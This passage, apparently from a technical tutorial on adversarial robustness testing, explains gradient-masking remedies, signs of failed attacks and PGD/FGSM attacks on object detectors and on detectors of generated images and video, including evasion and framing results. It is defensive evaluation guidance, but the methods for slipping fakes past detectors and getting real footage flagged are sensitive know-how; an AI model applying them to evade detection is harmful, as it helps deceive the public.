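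Thermometer encoding is an example of shattered gradients. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 at ten levels. Raising the value by 8 gray levels, to about 0.69, leaves the code unchanged, but a slightly larger increase would turn another zero into a one. Because the code changes only in such jumps, its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

When part of a model is non-differentiable, the tester can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The tester computes the loss with the real model, but during backpropagation replaces the non-differentiable part with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For thermometer encoding, this function is a ramp instead of a sudden jump. For an operation that changes the image only slightly, such as JPEG compression, it can be the identity function, which treats the output as if it were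 the input. Video codecs are also non-differentiable.

The stand-in is used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in the forward pass too, the attack was much weaker or failed completely, because it was attacking a different model. BPDA's gradients are approximate, so it often needs more steps.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with stochastic gradients by averaging the gradient over several random draws before each step. One defence in the study switched off parts of the network at random, and averaging 10 gradients was enough to attack it. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients. Using 10 draws per step takes about ten times as much computation as using one.

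Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the randomness to one value. If the attack still fails, randomness is not the reason, and the tester should look for an error in the attack. After switching the randomness back on, the tester also has to define success. Athalye and colleagues sometimes counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the same altered image in ten out of ten runs.

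Vanishing gradients often come from defences that "purify" an image by repeatedly adjusting it until it resembles the training data. BPDA can skip this process in the backward pass. The attack can also search over a new set of variables that produces only images the purifier would leave unchanged, so it doesn't need to backpropagate through the purifier.

| Defence | Form of masking | Reported accuracy | Remedy | Accuracy after the new attack |
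|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 80% | BPDA | 30% |
| JPEG compression and other image transformations, ImageNet | Shattered, some also stochastic | Over 60% for the strongest | BPDA, EOT or both | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | EOT | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, a purifier, CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 46% | BPDA | 9% |

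The second defence has an ℓ2 limit, and the others have a budget of 0.031. The 30% for thermometer encoding is lower than the 47% that Athalye and colleagues report for ordinary adversarial training. They explain that the defended model had trained against a weak attack and so had not learned to resist a stronger one. The obfuscated gradients hid the model's weakness and also made its training less effective.

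### Warning signs

A tester can first run the same attack code on an undefended model. Accuracy should fall close to zero within a few steps. If it doesn't, the code or the settings are wrong. An attack that passes this check may still fail on the model under test, and Carlini et al. and Athalye et al. describe several signs of such a failure.

**FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD.** PGD can use more information than FGSM, so it should give lower accuracy. If it gives higher accuracy, it may be stuck at a local maximum, or its steps may be too short to cover the budget. Plotting the loss after each step for a few images can show which problem it is. The loss should mostly rise, and if it jumps up and down, a smaller step size may help.

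**A transfer or query attack beats the white-box attack.** An attacker with the weights can do everything an attacker without them can, so accuracy should be lower under the white-box attack. The original test of thermometer encoding showed this sign, with accuracy of 80% under the white-box attack but 67% under a transfer attack from an ordinary adversarially trained model.

Croce and Hein's tests of 28 deterministic CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness give a rough check of how reliable this sign is. On nine of the models, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy more than 10 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. The query-based Square Attack beat Auto-PGD on seven of those nine and on none of the other 19, so the sign missed two serious failures but gave no false alarms. It is less useful on MNIST, where Square Attack matched or beat the gradient attacks on all nine models,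 including some where the gap to AutoAttack was small.

An attack that does not reach 100% success with a huge budget has failed. With a budget of 255 gray levels, the attacker can replace the image with any other image, so no model can be robust. At 128, the attacker can turn every image the same gray, so any accuracy above random guessing means that the attack has missed adversarial examples. The step size has to grow with the budget in this test, because 100 steps of 2 gray levels can change a pixel by at most 200. Accuracy that rises as the budget grows is also a sign of a failed attack.

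**More steps keep helping.** If doubling the number of steps still lowers accuracy, the search has not finished and the reported accuracy is too high. If accuracy stops falling, more steps of the same attack won't help, but a different attack still might, because a run also stops improving when its gradient is zero or it is repeating a cycle.

If random search finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, the PGD attack has probably failed. Random sampling is a very inefficient way to search the perturbation ball, so PGD should already have found any weakness that random points reveal. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random points for each of about a hundred images.

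Recording the share of gradient entries that are exactly zero can also reveal rounding problems directly. These tests are better at showing that an attack has failed than that it has worked. Croce and Hein found inadequate evaluations even in papers that had tried to follow the advice of Carlini and colleagues.

### What the path of an attack can reveal

A PGD run produces a series of images, and a tester can record what happens at each one. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested whether these records can distinguish more robust models from less robust ones. The study used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grayscale images of clothing in ten classes, and a network with only two convolutional layers. It compared a model with ordinary training to two adversarially trained models, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on the 0–1 scale.

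| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

These accuracies come from 20-step PGD with three restarts. Durgule made the records by attacking 3,000 correctly classified images per model, with one random start per image, and measuring at every step the loss, how closely the gradient's direction matched the previous one, and whether the label had changed.

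The two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves, and their average final losses differed by only 0.052. But gradient alignment at the first step averaged 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the model trained at 0.2, where 1 means the same direction. The model trained at 0.2 was more robust but had less stable gradients, so high alignment was not a sign of robustness. Durgule concluded that steps-to-failure, the number of steps before the label first changes, separated the models most clearly.

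The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The published loss curves are for a budget of 0.1, where the two models' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points. The 60-point gap occurs at 0.2. Similar curves at 0.1 are therefore unsurprising and do not show that loss curves would miss a large difference.

Steps-to-failure is also closely related to robust accuracy, because images that never fail count as robust. Based on the accuracies in the table, about 85% of the correctly classified images survive at 0.1 for one model and 89% for the other. Steps-to-failure mainly separates these two models from the one with ordinary training, which usually fails at the first step. The study covers one dataset and one small network, and Durgule does not claim that the results apply more widely.

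The records are more useful for checking an attack than for ranking models. If the attack succeeds on many images only in the last few steps, the run was probably too short. Gradient alignment can reveal a cycle. In one run by Doldo and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 model, the similarity between successive signed gradients settled at about 0.7, while each signed gradient became identical to the one two steps earlier. PGD was alternating between two points, although a smooth alignment curve might have suggested that it was working well.

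### A checklist for a published robustness table

Carlini and colleagues warn that no checklist is necessary or sufficient for a sound evaluation, and that some of the strongest defences do not meet every item on theirs. A reader can still learn a lot about a table from these questions:

1. Does the paper give the norm and the budget in original pixel units? If the attack ran on normalised images, the true budget may be several times smaller.
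2. Does it give the clean accuracy, the number of images and how the researchers chose them? With 1,000 images, a difference of 2 points between models may be chance.
3. Is the number of steps times the step size at least 2ε? If not, the attack could not search the whole ball.
4. Did the researchers try more steps and several random starts, and did accuracy stop falling?
5. Did they use a margin loss as well as cross-entropy? This matters most when accuracy under attack is close to clean accuracy.
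6. Did the attack go through the whole defence, with a stand-in for any non-differentiable part and averaging over any randomness? An attack on the classifier alone does not test the defended system.
7. Is there a transfer or query attack, and is it weaker than the white-box attack?
8. Does accuracy fall to zero as the budget grows?
9. Does the final figure count an image as robust only if it survived every attack? Separate rows for each attack cannot show this, and the lowest row may still be too high.
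10. Does the test include an attack that the researchers did not use in training? A model can adapt to the particular attack it trained on.
11. Are the code and weights public? Tramèr and colleagues relied partly on source code to design their adaptive attacks.

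## Attacking object detectors and detectors of generated images

FGSM and PGD need only the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, so their update rules also work on object detectors and generated-image detectors, but the tester has to change the loss and the measure of success.

### What an object detector predicts

An object detector evaluates many candidate positions in an image, often thousands. For each one, it predicts the position and size of a box and a score for every class. Some designs add an objectness score, which estimates whether the candidate contains any object. A filtering step then drops low-scoring candidates and boxes that nearly duplicate a higher-scoring one.

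The training loss has a term for each kind of prediction:

L = L_class + λ₁ · L_box + λ₂ · L_obj

The class term is large when a candidate that matches a true object gets the wrong label. The box term grows as the predicted box moves away from the true one. The objectness term penalises low scores on objects and high scores on background. Detectors without an objectness score use the class term to separate objects from background, for example with an extra "no object" class.

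The simplest attack raises the whole loss. Its weights λ₁ and λ₂ were tuned for training, but they also influence which mistakes the attack produces. If the box and class terms pull a pixel value in opposite directions, the signed step follows whichever has the larger weighted gradient. A tester interested in one kind of failure should therefore attack the relevant term:

| Goal | What the attack changes |
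|---|---|
| Missing objects | Lowers objectness and class scores where there are true objects |
| False objects | Raises these scores on background |
| Mislabelled objects | Raises the class loss, or lowers it for a chosen wrong label |
| Misplaced boxes | Raises the box loss |

Computing an object detector's loss involves pairing candidate boxes with true objects. These pairs can change from one PGD step to the next, which makes the loss jump. The loss also leaves out the step that filters the boxes, so it can rise without changing the final list. The tester therefore has to run the complete detector on the attacked image to see whether the attack worked.

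### Mean average precision

Testers measure attacks on object detectors by how far mean average precision (mAP) falls. Robust accuracy does not apply directly because an attack that hides one of ten cars in a street scene, for example, is neither a clear success nor a clear failure.

The first step in the calculation is to decide which predicted boxes are correct. A correct box has the right label and enough overlap with a true box, measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box 100 pixels square is 10 pixels too far right and 10 too low, the IoU is 8,100 / 11,900, or 0.68. If the box is off by 20 pixels in each direction, the IoU falls to 0.47.

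Average precision (AP) then summarises the results for one class as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of boxes that are right, and recall is the share of objects found. Suppose the test images contain four cars and the detector returns five boxes labelled "car", which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The detector finds the first two cars at a precision of 1 and the third at 3/4. It misses the fourth, which counts as 0, so the AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. If precision rises again further down the list, the standard calculation uses the higher value.

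The mAP is the average over all classes. On MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, it is also an average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The box with an IoU of 0.68 counts as correct at four of the ten.

Different attacks on the four-car example lower AP by different amounts:

| Effect of the attack | Boxes in order of confidence | AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 0.69 |
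| Two of the three found cars lose their boxes | right, wrong, wrong | 0.25 |
| Three false boxes appear with the highest confidence | wrong, wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 0.32 |
| Three false boxes appear with the lowest confidence | right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong, wrong | 0.69 |

AP does not change in the last row because the false boxes have lower confidence than every correct one. They could still matter in a system that acts on low-confidence boxes. A fall in mAP also does not show which kind of mistake caused it. It helps to report the number of missed and false objects as well, at the confidence cut-off the system will use.

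### DetecBench

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* has the largest comparison of object detectors under these attacks. It tests 61 detectors, mainly on MS-COCO, ranging from Faster R-CNN, an early deep-learning design, to recent transformer-based models. The attacks are FGSM, PGD and BIM, which is PGD without a random start. All three are untargeted and have a budget of 8 gray levels. PGD and BIM take up to 20 steps of about 2.6 gray levels each (0.01 on the 0–1 scale).

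The benchmark measures each detector's reliability as the lower of its mAP values under BIM and PGD. This is less strict than the per-image rule for classifiers because mAP pools boxes from the whole test set. Choosing the more damaging attack for each image could lower mAP further.

The attacks' effect appeared to level off after about ten steps. Under FGSM, most detectors with a higher clean mAP also kept a higher mAP. Under the multi-step attacks, this relationship was weak at best, and the summary of findings lists no correlation. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have suggested that more accurate detectors are also more robust.

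A few detectors, including DINO, GLIP and RTMDet, did well on clean images and relatively well under attack, but only with large backbones (the networks that extract image features). Transformer backbones were only marginally better than convolutional ones. On one image, PGD made a Deformable DETR model detect objects that did not exist, whereas blur and fog made it miss most of the real ones. A single image does not show which mistake PGD causes more often.

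*SemSegBench & DetecBench* uses general attacks because they run on every architecture without adaptation. It acknowledges that they may miss weaknesses specific to object detection, but argues that this matters little because it aims to compare models rather than measure their absolute robustness. However, if an attack works less well on one architecture, the ranking can be wrong too.

In the benchmark's own tests of segmentation models, which label every pixel, for example, a model called Mask2Former looked slightly more robust than the others under 20 steps of PGD at 8 gray levels. With 40 steps at only 2 gray levels, its mean IoU fell to 0.35%, while that of a SegFormer model fell to 3.8%. Since a larger budget cannot make a model more robust, Mask2Former's true worst-case mean IoU at 8 gray levels is also at most 0.35%, and it had looked more robust only because it was harder for PGD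 to attack.

### A single score and a threshold

A generated-image detector usually computes one raw output z and turns it into a score s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where a high score means "generated". The decision at the threshold τ, like a classifier's label, has no useful gradient, so the attack has to use the gradient of the score.

The cross-entropy loss already gives the correct attack direction for both generated and real images. For a generated image, the loss is −log s and its gradient is −(1 − s)∇ₓz. For a real image, the loss is −log(1 − s) and its gradient is s∇ₓz. The factors (1 − s) and s are positive, so a signed step always lowers the score of a generated image and raises the score of a real one. Neither the loss nor its gradient depends on the threshold.

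Using z as the loss is safer because 1 − s can round to zero when the detector scores an image as almost certainly generated.

The attack succeeds only if it pushes the score below the detector's threshold, τ. If τ is 0.2 but the attack code stops as soon as the score falls below 0.5, the code counts an image that stops at 0.4 as a success, although the detector still flags it. Running all the steps and saving the lowest score avoids this mistake and lets the tester calculate results for any threshold without repeating the attack.

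### Why both directions need a test

Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 generated images before the attack, a true-positive rate of 90%. If the tester attacks these 900 and 180 of them (20%) stay flagged, the true-positive rate under attack is 180 / 1,000, or 18%.

The 18% does not measure framing, and a developer can improve it by making framing easier. Suppose a typical generated image has z = 6, a typical real photograph has z = −3, and an attack within the budget can move z by 5 in either direction. The attacked generated image ends at 1 and the attacked photograph at 2. With a cut-off of z = 0, the detector flags both, so evasion fails but framing succeeds. If the developer raises the cut-off to z = 3, the detector flags neither, so framing fails but evasion succeeds.

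No threshold stops both attacks here, because it would have to be above 2 to avoid flagging the photograph and no higher than 1 to catch the generated image. A threshold low enough to stop evasion still lets the attack on the photograph succeed, so a detector tested only for evasion can look robust just because its threshold is low.

### Early attacks and RAID

Research on these attacks predates today's image generators. In 2020, Carlini and Farid attacked a detector of generated images and reported the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means every pair is in the wrong order. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.0005 with access to the model and to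 0.22 without.

Mavali, Ricker and colleagues studied newer detectors in *Fake It Until You Break It* (2024). Eddoubi and colleagues report that these detectors lacked robustness in both white-box and black-box settings, and note that attacks transfer better between detectors with similar architectures. Eddoubi's group built RAID, a public set of attacked images, so that developers could test a new detector without running an attack.

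RAID starts from 4,800 real images and 19,200 images from four text-to-image models: DeepFloyd IF and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked all 24,000 with PGD, Auto-PGD and CWA, an attack designed for transfer. They ran each attack at budgets of 8, 16 and 32 gray levels, which gave 216,000 attacked images. The gradients came from seven detectors with different designs. Three are based on CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and captions, and the other four are convolutional networks, one of which uses only small patches.

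Several published detectors did poorly on RAID's unaltered images. The ResNet-50 detector by Wang and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance, but reached 0.99 after retraining on suitable data. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained four of the seven detectors before the attack, because fooling a detector that already fails shows little.

The attack used ten PGD steps, starting from the original image. The step size was about 2.6 gray levels for the smallest perturbation budget and 7.7 for the other two. More steps can make a perturbation too specific to the models that supplied its gradients, but using 30 steps instead of ten changed the results by at most 4.6 percentage points. Random noise within the same budgets lowered AUROC by only 10% to 16%, so general image damage does not explain the much larger falls under PGD.

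The table gives AUROC at a budget of 16 gray levels. Each row names the network and the first author of the detector's original paper.

| Target | Its own gradients | Most effective other detector | Least effective other detector | Other six combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Wang) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Modified ResNet-50 (Corvi) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| ConvNeXt (Chen) | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
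| Small patches (Cavia) | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| CLIP (Chen) | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| CLIP (Ojha) | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| CLIP, several layers (Koutlis) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

No detector withstood the white-box attack. When the perturbations came from a single other detector, their effect depended mostly on how similar the two networks were. Perturbations from one CLIP-based detector worked well on the other two CLIP-based detectors but barely affected the two ResNet-50 detectors, and the reverse was largely true. A tester who picked the wrong source model could have reported an AUROC of 0.95 for a detector whose AUROC falls to 0.00 under the white-box attack.

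Even the white-box attack was not always as strong as it could be. When it used the gradients of the last detector in the table, that detector's AUROC rose from 0.03 to 0.05 to 0.07 as the budget grew. At 32 gray levels, perturbations computed on another CLIP-based detector lowered its AUROC to 0.01. Both results are warning signs that the attack missed better perturbations, but they do not affect the conclusion here because 0.07 is already close to the worst possible value.

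### What the RAID figures measure

RAID's AUROC combines evasion and framing, because the attack lowers the scores of generated images and raises those of real ones. In the earlier example, attacking both images gives the generated one a score of 1 and the real one a score of 2, which puts them in the wrong order. Attacking only the generated image leaves the real one at −3, so the order stays right. An AUROC near zero therefore does not show how well evasion or framing would work alone. RAID includes attacked images that are real and attacked images that are generated, so a developer can calculate the success rates of evasion and framing separately at the threshold they plan to use.

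Eddoubi and colleagues also define "attack success rate" unusually, as the percentage by which AUROC falls. An attack that reduces a detector's AUROC from 1.0 to 0.5, which is chance level, has a success rate of only 50%. These figures are therefore not comparable with ordinary success rates.

The budgets are also large for images. Structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, averaged 0.85 at 8 gray levels, 0.63 at 16 and 0.47 at 32. Eddoubi and colleagues do not claim that the changes are imperceptible, and they describe the two larger budgets as worst cases. They still recommend reporting results at these two budgets, because transfer attacks usually need larger changes than white-box attacks.

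### Detectors that the attack never saw

The six-detector attacks in the table still had an advantage, since most of the targets had a close relative among the six. A harder test is to use perturbations from all seven on detectors with no part in the attack. These are the AUROC values for five independently trained detectors:

| Detector | Clean | 8 gray levels | 16 gray levels | 32 gray levels |
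|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

OmniAID and DDA failed badly, while the other three lost between a fifth and a quarter of their AUROC at 16 gray levels. Four more detectors, which Eddoubi and colleagues built from other pre-trained networks, fell from 0.82–0.89 to 0.65–0.75. These smaller falls may reflect real robustness or only a poor match with the seven source models. RAID can therefore show that a detector is not robust, but a good result does not show that it is, as Eddoubi and colleagues also warn.

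Two commercial detectors were also tested on 50 generated images. Sightengine's accuracy fell from 66% to 0%, and Hive's fell from 60% to 44%. The sample was small, so Hive's drop amounts to only eight images.

The results also depend on the attack. PGD here raises the average of the detectors' cross-entropy losses, which gives each detector's gradient a weight of 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the detector assigns to the correct class. This weight is small when the detector is confidently right and close to 1 when it is confidently wrong, so the attack gives the most weight to detectors it has already fooled. Dong and colleagues had found that averaging logits worked better for ImageNet classifiers.

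CWA transferred better than PGD at small budgets. It lowered AUROC on detectors left out of the attack by an average of 86% at 8 gray levels, compared with 71% for PGD. At 32 gray levels, the averages were almost equal. Auto-PGD was only slightly better than PGD at every budget.

JPEG compression can weaken these perturbations. With perturbations of 16 gray levels, the attack lowered the AUROC of the CLIP-based detectors by 87–98% without compression and by 45–67% after compression at quality 75. Compression made much less difference for the other detectors. The attack did not account for compression. An attacker who expected it could average gradients over compressed versions of the image, although Eddoubi and colleagues expect this to reduce transfer.

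### FGSM and PGD as transfer baselines

Papers that propose a new black-box attack often compare it with FGSM and PGD. In these comparisons, FGSM and PGD are transfer attacks, which use gradients from another model, called a surrogate. The table row may be labeled only "PGD", so readers can easily mistake it for a white-box result.

Du, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *TIGA*, made this kind of comparison on generated faces, with a budget of 16 gray levels. Their four targets were classifiers that they had fine-tuned as detectors, all with over 95% accuracy on unattacked test images. FGSM and PGD each used a single surrogate and never queried the target. The figures are the share of correctly flagged fakes that passed as real after the attack:

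| Target | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.6% | 28.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.9% | 83.3% |
| DeiT | 91.1% | 85.0% |
| Swin | 96.4% | 94.4% |
| Average | 93.5% | 72.7% |

PGD did worse than FGSM on every target. This is common in transfer tests, and Dong and colleagues saw the same pattern on ImageNet, though in a white-box test it would be a sign of failure. FGSM also damaged the images much more, averaging 102 on a quality scale where lower is better, compared with 36 for PGD.

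Perturbations computed on one other model rarely fooled ResNet-50, but the 28.2% does not mean that ResNet-50 resists PGD. White-box PGD, which the comparison did not test, might succeed on nearly every image, as it did on the detectors in RAID.

The four rows are also not independent trials. For the last three targets, the FGSM images have the same quality score and pass as real at the same rates on five other detectors. The PGD images for these targets also have matching pass rates on those detectors. Du and colleagues probably used one set of attacked images for all three targets and a second set for ResNet-50. They don't name the surrogate or give the number of PGD steps in their experimental setup, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the choice of surrogate.

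A failed transfer can make a fake easier to catch. Effort, a detector that was not involved in the attack, classified 22% of the unaltered fakes as real, but none after PGD. On another detector based on CLIP, the share fell from 21% to 6% for three of the four target settings. The perturbation seems to have added traces that these detectors associate with generated images.

The other attacks in the comparison had more information. Square Attack, for example, could query the target up to 1,000 times, and it succeeded on 99.9% of images on average. The new attack also queried the target and used three surrogates, so its 100% success rate is not evidence that it would beat PGD with equal access. A stronger transfer baseline would combine several surrogates and use momentum or an attack such as CWA. A white-box PGD result on each target would show how much room for improvement remained.

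## Attacking video detectors

A detector of generated video gives one score to a whole clip. FGSM and PGD treat the frames as one large input and otherwise work as they do on an image detector. But a clip goes through more processing than an image before the detector scores it, and some of that processing blocks gradients.

Attacks on video detectors are older than today's text-to-video models. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, for example, published attacks on deepfake detectors in 2022. The most detailed results for fully generated video come from Cakiroglu and colleagues, who attacked eleven detectors, including one of their own, Tau-Anchor, on CivicBench.

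### From file to score

Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encode every clip with the H.264 codec, scale the frames to 512 by 512 pixels and keep 11 frames at about 8 frames per second. Tau-Anchor then turns each frame into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the frame's content, and computes the score from the average embedding.

| Stage | What happens | Do gradients pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The codec rebuilds the frames from the compressed file | No, because the file holds discrete codes |
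| Resizing | Each new pixel becomes a weighted average of nearby old ones | Yes |
| Frame sampling | The detector keeps every k-th frame | Yes for the frames it keeps; the others get a gradient of zero |
| Saving | Each pixel value becomes a whole gray level | No, because rounding is a step function |
| Encoder | A network turns each frame into an embedding | Yes |
| Pooling over time | The detector averages the embeddings | Yes |
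| Threshold | The detector compares the score with τ | No, so the attack uses the score itself |

A perturbation affects the detector's output only if it is on a frame the detector samples. From a 49-frame clip at 24 frames per second, the detector keeps every third frame until it has 11, and the other 38 never reach the encoder. An attack that perturbs the wrong frames may therefore have no effect.

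Cakiroglu and colleagues perturb the 11 processed frames. For Tau-Anchor and the other detectors that read frames through a CLIP encoder, the gradient is then exact because it passes only through differentiable stages. Perturbing processed frames gives the attacker slightly more control than a real uploader has, because an uploader controls only the file and the platform may compress it again.

### One perturbation for the whole clip

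Eleven colour frames of 512 by 512 pixels contain about 8.65 million values, 57 times as many as a 224 by 224 colour image. PGD changes all these values at every step. Attacking the frames one at a time would be weaker because each frame's effect on the detector's score depends on the other frames.

Tau-Anchor shows how this happens. If e₁ to e₁₁ are the frame embeddings, each rescaled to length 1, the detector computes

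m = (e₁ + … + e₁₁) / 11, e = m / ‖m‖₂, s = w·e + b

where w and b are learned weights. The gradient of the score with respect to the average m is

(w − (w·e) e) / ‖m‖₂

This expression contains e, which depends on every frame. Perturbing ten frames therefore changes the best direction in which to perturb the eleventh. Attacking each frame separately would use directions that suit the original clip but may not suit the altered one. If a detector measures change between frames, a single frame has no score to attack.

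An attack can change every frame without exceeding ε, because ε limits each pixel value separately. Restricting the attack to a few frames makes it much weaker. Each frame embedding has length 1, so replacing one of the 11 frames can move the average embedding by at most 2/11, or about 0.18. On clips from AIGVDBench, a general benchmark of generated video, PGD on three frames at 32 gray levels made only 8% of 39 clips evade Tau-Anchor. PGD on all 11 frames succeeded on 97% at 16 gray levels.

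The tester also has to check success on the saved 8-bit clip. With a budget of 1 gray level and a step size of ε/4, PGD produces changes such as 0.25 or 0.75 gray levels, but a saved frame can hold only whole levels. Saving rounds a change of 0.25 to 0 and a change of 0.75 to 1, so the working copy can cross the threshold when the saved clip does not. Cakiroglu and colleagues saved and scored the clip every ten steps and counted an attack as successful only if the saved version crossed the threshold.

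### What CivicBench contains

CivicBench has 10,800 generated clips and 2,632 real ones. Eight open text-to-video models made the generated clips from the same 1,350 prompts, which describe invented politicians in nine kinds of scene, such as speeches, debates and protests. The real clips come from 1,324 openly licensed or public-domain videos, mostly from the White House, the US State Department, the US Senate, the Kremlin and recordings of demonstrations. The real clips cover only speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests.

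The real and generated clips come from different sources, so a detector could separate them without recognising generated content. Frame rate alone gives an AUROC of 0.895. When Cakiroglu and colleagues limited the real clips to those with the same sampled frame rate as the generated ones, Tau-Anchor's AUROC was 0.957, so it does not seem to depend on frame rate. The other detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.611 to 0.812.

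The comparison includes six published detectors with no defence against attacks:

- The CLIP probe is a linear classifier on embeddings from a standard CLIP encoder.
- ReStraV and D3 measure how frame features change over time.
- STREAM reads the compressed video stream.
- STREAM-MV and MV-MobileNet read only motion vectors, the codec's record of how blocks of pixels move between frames.

Four more detectors have some defence. Three follow a recipe by Mavali and colleagues, who studied attacks on image detectors. Each of the three puts a linear classifier on a CLIP encoder trained to resist attacks. The encoders R2 and R4 were adversarially fine-tuned with budgets of 2 and 4 gray levels, while Δ-CLIP was adversarially pre-trained on a large scale. The fourth detector, by Shahjahan and colleagues, combines CLIP features with the noise that a denoising filter removes from each frame.

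Tau-Anchor also starts from Δ-CLIP. Training updates the last four of the encoder's 32 blocks, using real and generated clips attacked with one random-start FGSM step. An extra loss term pushes attacked fakes further above the threshold.

Cakiroglu and colleagues used AIGVDBench to train all the detectors except D3, which needs no training. They then set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of CivicBench's real clips.

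### Evasion and framing results

The attacks were PGD with 100 steps of ε/4, Auto-PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, and Square Attack with 1,000 queries. The budgets (ε) were 1, 2 and 4 gray levels. Changes this small are hard to see. Even at 4 gray levels, successful attacks had a median peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 37 decibels.

The evasion attacks targeted only generated clips that the detector had flagged. At 4 gray levels, Tau-Anchor still flagged about 75% of the attacked clips, so its true-positive rate fell from 77.9% to 58.5%.

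In the table, a robust detector would have high true-positive rates under evasion and low false-alarm rates under framing.

| Detector | Fakes flagged, clean | Evasion, 1 level | Evasion, 2 | Evasion, 4 | Framing, 1 level | Framing, 2 | Framing, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP probe | 36.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ReStraV | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| D3 | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
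| STREAM | 30.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| STREAM-MV | 11.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 81.2% |
| MV-MobileNet | 8.6% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 56.5% |
| Mavali, R2 | 38.1% | 23.6% | 16.4% | 13.5% | 26.1% | 53.6% | 88.4% |
| Mavali, R4 | 39.4% | 33.9% | 28.9% | 23.9% | 21.7% | 30.4% | 62.3% |
| Mavali, Δ-CLIP | 18.2% | 13.5% | 13.0% | 9.9% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 10.1% |
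| Shahjahan | 23.3% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 91.3% | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| Tau-Anchor | 77.9% | 73.1% | 66.8% | 58.5% | 12.4% | 14.1% | 22.2% |

With the smallest possible change, the undefended detectors missed nearly all the fakes, and four of them flagged nearly every attacked real clip. The evasion figures for ReStraV and D3 are weak evidence, because these detectors flagged almost no fakes even before the attack. Results on the general benchmarks AIGVDBench and GenVidBench are better evidence. STREAM flagged 93.0% of unaltered fakes on AIGVDBench and 97.9% on GenVidBench, but none on either after a 2-gray-level attack. The CLIP probe's detection rate also fell to zero on both, from 77.6% and 98.9%.

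The detectors with R2 and R4 show why a tester needs to attack both fake and real clips. At 4 gray levels, the R4 version still flagged about 61% of the fakes it had originally caught, but the framing attack made it flag 62.3% of the real clips. The result on fakes alone could suggest moderate robustness.

The Δ-CLIP version had the lowest framing rate, but it detected only 18.2% of the fakes before any attack. With the threshold from its training data, it flagged 35.1% of CivicBench's real clips. Cakiroglu and colleagues had to raise the threshold a lot to cut false alarms to 5%, which made framing harder and detection much worse.

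Tau-Anchor was the only detector that combined useful clean accuracy with substantial robustness. Framing at 2 gray levels raised its false-alarm rate from 8% to 14%. The rate started above 5% because a large share of the attacked clips came from legislatures, where Tau-Anchor makes more mistakes. The samples were small, with 225 generated and 185 real clips for Tau-Anchor and at most 80 generated and 69 real clips for most other detectors. At 4 gray levels, the 95% interval for Tau-Anchor's true-positive rate is 54.0% to 62.7%.

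The framing results also held on 71 real official statements from another dataset, DF26. At 1 gray level, four undefended detectors flagged every statement, while Tau-Anchor flagged 14%, up from 10% before the attack.

### Where Tau-Anchor's robustness comes from

Most of the robustness at small budgets seems to come from the encoder. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained a version of Tau-Anchor without attacked clips or the extra loss term. At 2 gray levels, the share of attacked fakes that evaded detection was only 8.7 percentage points higher for this version than for the full one. At 4 gray levels, the difference was 18.2 points (33.3% compared with 15.1%).

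The extra loss term has a smaller effect. A model trained on the same encoder with the standard adversarial loss of Mądry and colleagues did about as well as the model with the extra term at 1 and 2 gray levels. At 4 gray levels, it missed 10.6 percentage points more of the fakes that both models had flagged before the attack.

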